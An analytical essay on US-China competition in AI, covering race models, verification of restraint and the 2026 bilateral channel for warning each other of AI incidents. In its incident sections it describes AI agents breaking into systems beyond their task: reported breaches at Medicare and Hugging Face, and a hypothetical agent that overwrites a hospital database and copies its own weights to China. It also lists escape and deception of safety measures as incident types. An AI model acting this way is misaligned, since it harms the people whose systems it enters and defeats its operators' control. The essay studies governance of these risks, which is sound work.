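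Relative gains matter most when there are only two competitors. When there are several, a state that refuses to cooperate with one rival might fall behind others that do cooperate. The race to build the most advanced AI is close to a contest between two states, so Grieco's point applies to it more than to most trade negotiations.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest models of the AI race, contains a similar idea. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. A team's score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner has taken, the less likely a disaster is. The model's "enmity" measures how much each team minds another's success, from zero, where a team doesn't care who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's success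 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams in the model know nothing about either team's ability, and a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in ability. The chance of disaster is then 50% when enmity is one, but zero when enmity is one half, because at that level neither team thinks winning is worth the added risk. The exact numbers depend on very simple assumptions, but they suggest that governments could make AI safer by becoming less hostile to each other, even if they never signed an agreement about AI.

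### The leader should keep its lead

Many American politicians and executives think the safest outcome is for the United States to stay ahead in AI. Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues quote him as insisting that "we are leading China, and all others". According to The Straits Times, he said that month that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

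Companies that worry more about AI safety make a related argument. Sarah Heck, head of public policy at Anthropic, said at a forum that same month, "You cannot do safety from second place." She was concerned that American safety measures would be futile if China won. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September call for democracies to keep their lead is part of the same argument. In an October 2024 essay quoted by Katzke and Futerman, he had gone further, urging a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

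All these companies would profit from policies that kept them ahead, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A country in second place has little influence over how the leader builds its systems. A leader with time to spare can also test its systems for longer without being overtaken. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this point, because when teams know each other's abilities, the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Doubling a small lead therefore doubles the team's precautions.

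The same result also shows the argument's weakness, because a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions. If Trump avoids guardrails in order to preserve the lead, he is not using it that way. The lead may also be too small to allow much caution. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. For her argument to support safety, Heck would need to say how large a lead is needed and what American companies would do more slowly once they had it.

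A large lead has its own dangers. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American lead will not last if China can steal the project's results, and that if China can't steal them, it may feel driven to attack the project before it succeeds. The second claim is less certain, since an attack on American data centres could start a nuclear war. But a government that feared permanent defeat might take risks it would normally avoid.

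Racing can also make a rival more likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Rendall and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, add that China does not yet appear set on a race to superintelligence. They want the United States to avoid provoking China into one, and to work on safety both alone and with others. By contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

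Experts disagree about China's AI goals. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese see several races and concentrate on spreading AI through their economy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, said that many Americans could not believe this and wondered about a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". He also described the limits on Chinese companies, which have far less money than their American competitors. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited a plan by Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, and concluded that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

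Wu's plan is evidence that at least one large Chinese company wants to build very powerful AI, which makes a one-sided American pause look risky. The plan is less relevant to a pause by both countries, a possibility that people who argue for racing often leave out. Jervis gives an example of the same omission, a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build one.

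The leader may even have more reason than its rival to want a mutual pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause always prefers a mutual pause to racing against a rival that has paused. It would probably win anyway, and racing adds risk. The state behind shares this preference only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. But these results assume that the leader keeps its advantage during a pause. American officials who expect China to use the time to catch up would reject that assumption, and they might well be right if nobody could verify the pause.

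### The fear of a trap

Beijing, as Sullivan described it, suspects that any American proposal to limit a capability is a trap. Chinese officials can believe this even if they accept that AI might escape human control, because a limit agreed today would leave the United States ahead. American chip restrictions make the suspicion more reasonable, since Washington is openly trying to hold back the same industry it wants to make safer.

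Washington has the opposite fear, that Beijing will use its weaker position to win concessions. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in which China claims to be behind and secures easier terms, citing China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Washington now believes the resulting agreements put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler, the former State Department official, did not think China had fallen behind by choice. He said its leading AI companies openly complained of having too little computing power, and he urged the Trump administration to approach talks with "clear-eyed expectations".

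American officials also suspect that China wants the technology it criticises. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to reproduce American models by training on their outputs, a method known as distillation. It said that this stripped away safety measures, but did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the practice. Americans who believe the accusation will doubt that China would hold back its own laboratories.

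Both governments are right that an agreement can be unfair. In the game, each side gets 2 from mutual restraint, but a real agreement might benefit one side much more than the other. With the high-risk figures, a state should still accept any agreement that it expects to last and that gives it more than −1, the payoff from racing alone. That includes terms slightly worse than having no race and no agreement. With the low-risk figures, it would demand at least 7.8, which no rival would offer. How much unfairness a government can tolerate therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is, and an official who calls every proposal a trap may doubt the danger.

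This reply is weaker if the government cares about relative gains. A state that would otherwise accept a gain of 1 may reject it if its rival gains 5. The problem is worse when an agreement lasts for years, because the side that gains more can use its advantage in the next negotiation. Jervis also noted that even leaders who want to preserve the status quo can't bind their successors. Trump's lack of interest in the dialogue Sullivan left him is a recent example.

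A government can make its proposal seem less like a trap by including limits on its own AI developers. Washington could inspect the most powerful unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic before asking China to inspect its developers' models. A government that only wanted to slow its rival would be less willing to do this. China could offer to restrict the release of a successful open-source model before asking America to restrict anything. These steps would not prove that either side was sincere, since inspections at home have other benefits.

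Some measures make sense even for a government that expects nothing in return. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was possible because both sides clearly benefited and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Americans were safer if Soviet officers could not launch missiles without permission. Similarly, an American company that found a reliable method to stop models from copying themselves might make Americans safer by sharing it with Chinese companies.

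### Checking restraint without giving away secrets

The last objection is that neither side could tell whether the other was holding back, and that finding out might help a rival. AI models are hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government could train a powerful model in secret while its diplomats signed an agreement.

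Even imperfect inspections can deter cheating. Suppose a government believes the low-risk figures and is therefore tempted to cheat. If its rival catches it early and starts racing too, it gets −5 instead of 7.8. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of early discovery exceeds about 45%. Inspections could therefore support an agreement even between governments that don't think AI is very dangerous, as long as each would discover cheating soon enough to respond. Discovery might come too late if a secret project could win within weeks.

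Under the high-risk figures, a state does not want to cheat, so checks serve only to reassure the other side. Katzke and Futerman rely on this when they argue that verification could be "far from perfect". They think a project to build superintelligence would need data centres so large that satellites and other intelligence methods could find them. They also expect help from whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into chips. But they admit these methods would become less reliable if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

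An inspection can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman take up an argument from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's study of why states so rarely agree to control arms. An inspector needs to see enough to know that the other side is keeping its word, but not so much that the visit helps in planning an attack. Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart, so checks on AI in general would have to reach into much of the economy and the armed forces. Checks on only the few largest training projects could be narrower, and states could make these checks safer still by keeping those projects separate from the computers that run military AI.

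Knowing a rival's abilities can be harmful even when it does not help anyone attack. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know each other's abilities. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind may drop precautions to stay ahead. In the earlier example with two hostile teams, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%. With enmity at one half, the chance rises from zero to about 42%. This is a reason to design inspections that show whether a state is obeying a limit without showing how good its models are, but not a reason to avoid inspections, because the teams in this model cannot agree to stop.

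Bucknall and colleagues examined these dangers for research on AI safety. They identified four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- It could make AI more powerful everywhere. For example, developers often train models with human feedback to make them behave better, and this also makes the models more useful.
- It could help the rival more than oneself.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in power grids that researchers study to estimate the damage from an AI cyberattack.
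- It could give a dishonest partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then judged that verification research and writing common protocols would be easier to share than building joint infrastructure or testing models together. Protocols mostly set down what everyone already knows. A method for proving how much computing power a company used for training need not reveal how to train a better model. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to do jointly, because the test itself may contain dangerous knowledge.

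Verification research also carries risks. An inspector in a data centre might learn about the building's security systems, and a partner who helped design a monitoring device could secretly build in a way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This would work better for software than for chips, which few people can examine. Several of these researchers work at organisations that promote dialogue with China, including the Safe AI Forum, so they may be inclined to look for ways around these problems. But they do not claim that cooperation is always safe, and their distinction between kinds of work is also useful to a sceptical official.

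The risk of leaks is therefore a strong objection to joint testing of the most dangerous abilities, but a weak objection to agreeing on what to report and how. A common definition of an AI incident, one of the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend, would reveal very little about either country's models. It would also leave both governments free to race, which may help explain why they could agree in 2026 to warn each other of incidents.

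## Warning each other of AI incidents

An incident channel is a line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI accident or attack. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026. Such a channel requires less of a government than any other kind of cooperation the shared-threat argument might support. The government only needs to believe that an AI system could do harm across borders and that an early warning would reduce the harm. It doesn't have to slow its developers down or admit foreign inspectors.

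### From a company to the other capital

A warning would normally pass through five stages:

1. A company discovers that its AI system has done something it shouldn't, or that someone has used the system in an attack.
2. The company tells its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident passes a threshold that the two governments have agreed on.
4. They send a message to the other capital.
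5. The other government responds, for instance by disconnecting computers, asking questions or deciding not to retaliate.

If one stage fails, the later ones don't happen. In the Medicare case, nearly eight weeks may have passed before OpenAI documented what its agent had done. For much of that time, the company may have had nothing to report, no matter how good the communication line between Washington and Beijing was.

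Sometimes the victim of an incident finds out first, as Hugging Face did in July. A useful channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings, and the government that receives a question needs a fast way to ask its own companies.

### A hospital loses its computers

Kyle Chan gives the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company's AI agent is collecting drug prices. One evening it reaches a login page at a hospital in Wuhan, finds a flaw in the software, gets in and overwrites the patient database. Doctors switch to paper and ambulances go to other hospitals. By midnight, Chinese investigators have traced the traffic to rented servers in Virginia.

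If the company's monitoring works, an engineer stops the agent within the hour and calls a government contact. Washington can then tell Beijing what the agent was doing, when it got in and how the hospital might restore its files. Chinese investigators can compare this account with their own logs. The comparison can't prove that the attack was an accident, but a prompt and detailed message makes an accident more believable, because a government that had ordered an attack on a hospital would be unlikely to admit it the same evening.

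If the monitoring fails, the United States will first learn of the incident through a message from Beijing. Before giving a substantive reply, the official who receives it has to find out which company rented the servers and persuade that company to search its records. Replying "We are looking into it" is better than silence, but after several hours it will sound like stalling.

Even a willing government would have to decide how much to reveal. If Washington describes the flaw in the software, every Chinese hospital can fix it, but Chinese intelligence could use the same flaw against American hospitals that haven't yet fixed it. Paul Triolo, who specialises in China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

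Now suppose that the agent has also copied itself, including its model weights, to computers in China. The American company can switch off its own servers but not the ones in China. Only the Chinese authorities can seize those, so warning them might be the only way to regain control. However, the copies would also give China an advanced American model, which the US government has spent years trying to prevent. Even if officials in both countries sincerely feared runaway AI, the Americans might hesitate to reveal where the copies were, and the Chinese might be tempted to keep one.

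### Mythos and the talks of 2026

Official talks on AI had lapsed when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos appeared in the spring of 2026. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. People in government and industry saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. Jake Sullivan, who had failed to interest the incoming Trump team in continuing the dialogue, said the team's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks".

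This alarm was mainly about what hackers could do with a powerful tool. It is less clear what alarmed Beijing. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which he connected with their shortage of computing power. Chinese officials might have worried about American cyberattacks, falling further behind, or both. Mythos gave the two governments a reason to talk, but they may not have feared the same thing.

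A senior American official said just before the Beijing summit in May that the form of any channel was "yet to be determined". Trump and Xi then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI but did not publish a design for a channel.

The more specific proposal came on 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House. Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the discussion. Those controls had divided the delegations in Geneva and were the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

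Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not say then whether it accepted. It agreed within the week.

Putting the proposal into trade talks helped because Bessent and He meet often and can reach their leaders quickly. But neither man's main job is computer security, and an official who receives a warning will need to understand server logs. Triolo thinks both governments would probably need technical staff for this, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutes.

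### Two texts and two names

Both governments published what they had agreed in Washington. The American fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same sentences, but it calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and doesn't use the term "super intelligence".

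The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. It politely avoided adopting the term without contradicting Trump, replying that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

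The difference probably won't matter much in daily use, because the Trump administration uses SI for AI of every kind, but it could matter in a dispute. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and by that definition the agent in the Wuhan hospital would not cause an "SI incident". The American text doesn't settle the point, since it applies the term only to "the applicable emerging technologies". A government that wanted to avoid an embarrassing notification could exploit this ambiguity.

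The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called it an "important pathway" for global AI and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in a post that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A channel limited to warnings is attractive partly because it is compatible with both positions. If Chinese officials try to turn the dialogue into a step towards UN rules, the Americans may well leave.

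### What happened in November

According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that, besides the alert channel, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but when asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition" (both quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI.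 The Korea Times had expected the leaders' meeting to be the next exchange, and the governments may regard it that way. But the meeting lasted an hour and also covered farm exports and Iran, so specialists could hardly have compared testing methods there, and there is no clear public sign that they met separately.

It is also uncertain whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said soon after the Washington summit that he understood it was already running (China Central Television, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026). But in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and The Straits Times reported after the Shenzhen meeting that its scope and operation remained unclear. Rudd may have meant only that officials already had each other's phone numbers.

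The governments have yet to explain publicly:

- what counts as an incident
- which office in each capital sends and receives messages
- how soon a warning must follow the discovery
- what the warning must contain
- whether a government has to warn the other or merely may

A separate military agreement could complicate these warnings. The Chinese list of outcomes from Washington also says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI system disrupted a naval radar, officials would have to know which of the two lines to use, or use both and make sure the messages agreed.

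Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The Shenzhen meeting mostly supports him, since it produced guardrails without a definition and an unwritten understanding on military decisions. But his reason applies better to limits on AI than to warnings. A government can tell its rival about an AI incident at a hospital without losing ground in the race, so the rivalry doesn't explain why the two sides couldn't at least agree on what to report.

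Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested an even more modest start. He told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. This is a sensible way to begin, but the two governments could have that conversation many times without deciding who in each country would receive a warning about an AI incident.

### What should trigger a warning

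Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a warning is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan would look for serious physical or economic harm. Bessent's threshold in September was a national security event. These thresholds would produce very different numbers of warnings, as three cases show. Two of them, the hospital in Wuhan and a breach of a Chinese government portal like the one at Medicare, are hypothetical.

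| Threshold | Hugging Face break-in | A Medicare-style breach in China | The hospital in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes, if purely domestic cases count | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | No | Yes |
| National security event (Bessent) | Unclear | Probably | Probably |

Triolo's trigger is easy to apply, because investigators can usually establish whether an agent had permission to enter a system. But agents may soon enter so many systems without permission that officials stop reading the warnings carefully. Chan's threshold would reduce the number of warnings, but it would not cover an agent that got into a power grid and broke nothing, and a government that found such an intruder would be very alarmed. Bessent's threshold would cover that case, but it leaves each government to judge its own national security,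 so a government that wants to keep quiet can decide that an incident doesn't meet the threshold.

The harm an accident does is therefore a poor guide to whether it could start a conflict. A better rule might combine the proposals by requiring an immediate warning of any intrusion into a short list of sensitive systems, such as power grids and military networks, and a warning of incidents elsewhere only if they do serious damage. The superpowers' 1976 protocol likewise covered incidents that the other side might misread, even if no one was hurt.

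Melanie Sisson sorts incidents by kind rather than size, distinguishing research accidents from deliberate attacks. Stating the kind in a warning would help the recipient decide whether to look for a culprit. But requiring officials to identify it before they send a warning would be dangerous, since they might wait days to find out. They could instead send a first message marked "cause unknown" and correct it later.

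Some incidents fit neither of her categories. China Central Television relayed a CNN report from September that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo. Because of the mistake, the armed forces prepared to board the ship as a nuclear threat, until an officer checked the intelligence report more closely. Nobody had used AI to attack anyone, and the chatbot had not escaped. If the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would surely have wanted an explanation, but neither government has published anything that shows whether it would call this an AI incident.

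### Who has to tell the government

The two governments can warn each other reliably only if companies tell them about incidents. Triolo said that both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Some rules for reporting AI incidents already exist in both countries. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), California's SB 53 law requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including theft of a model's weights and loss-of-control events. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies about 72 hours to report. The same article describes Chinese frameworks that require rapid reporting of serious incidents, but it doesn't give a deadline.

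It presents these rules as a sign of convergence. So does the Strategic Foresight Group, whose proposed global compact covers both AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of human control, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*. The convergence is real but limited, because the American duties come from individual states, while the officials who would have to warn Beijing work for the federal government. Someone would have to pass a report quickly from California or New York to Washington. At the federal level, Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. This voluntary access would help officials find dangerous abilities before a release, but it would not help them learn of an accident afterward.

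China's reporting duties may be weaker than GCSP's description suggests. In late October, Hu Naying of CAICT was still recommending that companies report incidents, which suggests that not all of them had to. The 2023 measures on generative AI also don't cover unreleased models. If Chinese companies don't have to report accidents that happen during internal tests, Beijing might not know about them and so couldn't warn Washington, even if it were being honest.

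A 72-hour deadline would have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI waited at least four weeks after documenting the breach before it notified Australia, and a three-day rule would have required notice by mid-August at the latest. But 72 hours is too slow for a crisis between rivals. GCSP compares the 72-hour window to practice in aviation and public health, where the report mainly helps investigators prevent the next accident. In the Wuhan example, Chinese investigators traced the attack to Virginia within a few hours. An American company could comply with the New York rule and still report the accident two days after Beijing had concluded that it was an attack. Regulators would need a much shorter deadline for incidents that reach into another country, perhaps an hour for a first notice, with details to follow.

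GCSP also suggests a standard definition of a critical incident, which would include autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, stolen weights, failed biological safeguards, deception that bypasses safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and significant loss of control. This definition would suit company reports to a regulator, which can learn a lot from small failures, but it would be too broad for warnings between the two governments. AI systems often behave outside their intended limits, and neither government would tell its rival every time. The threshold for reporting to a domestic regulator should therefore be lower than the threshold for warning the other government.

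Companies may also resist. An American developer that reports an accident in China could face lawsuits at home and bad publicity, and Chinese officials already cite American accidents when they criticize the United States. Still, at least one company has shown interest. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, told China Central Television that there had been discussion of something like a "red phone", a basic, practical way for the two countries to contact each other.

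### What a sceptic could sign

After the Washington summit, Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak. This was a change from May, when he had spoken of keeping models away from non-state actors. American AI agents broke into Hugging Face between the two remarks, which may explain why he added uncontrollable agents. The addition is modest evidence that at least one senior American official now takes loss of control seriously enough to raise it with Beijing.

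The agreement is much weaker evidence, because it covers such a wide range of subjects. A government could sign it if it worried only about terrorists with stolen models, or only about a rival mistaking an accident for an attack, or if it simply wanted something to announce at the end of a state visit. When Trump agreed to the channel, CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* noted that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. At the Shenzhen summit he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Evidently he could approve the channel without accepting the shared-threat argument.

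A signature reveals little about whether a government really fears losing control of AI. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. If a fearful government would sign with a probability of 95% and an unworried one with a probability of 80%, the signature should raise the observer's estimate only to about 34%. Suppose instead that the government forces its companies to report every escape by an unreleased model and passes the serious cases to its rival. If a fearful government would do this with a probability of 40% and an unworried one with a probability of 10%, the estimate should rise to about 63%. These percentages are invented, but the second estimate rises more because an unworried government would be much less willing than a fearful one to take the more demanding step.

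There is some evidence that the fear is spreading. The Chinese programme in which Rudd appeared also showed Geoffrey Hinton arguing that the threat is shared and comparing it to nuclear war. A state broadcaster would be unlikely to show this to millions of viewers if the Party objected to the idea. But the programme also dwelt on American accidents and the American military's enthusiasm for AI, so the producers may have liked Hinton's warning because it made the United States look reckless.

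The messages the two governments send will be better evidence of whether they treat loss of control as a shared threat than their agreement to send them. If the first messages are about criminals and terrorists, the governments will have used the channel without addressing the harder subject of loss of control. If either government reports that a model from one of its own companies has escaped, before the other has noticed anything, it will have accepted embarrassment to warn a rival about an accident. Even then, it might only have wanted to avoid a misunderstanding.
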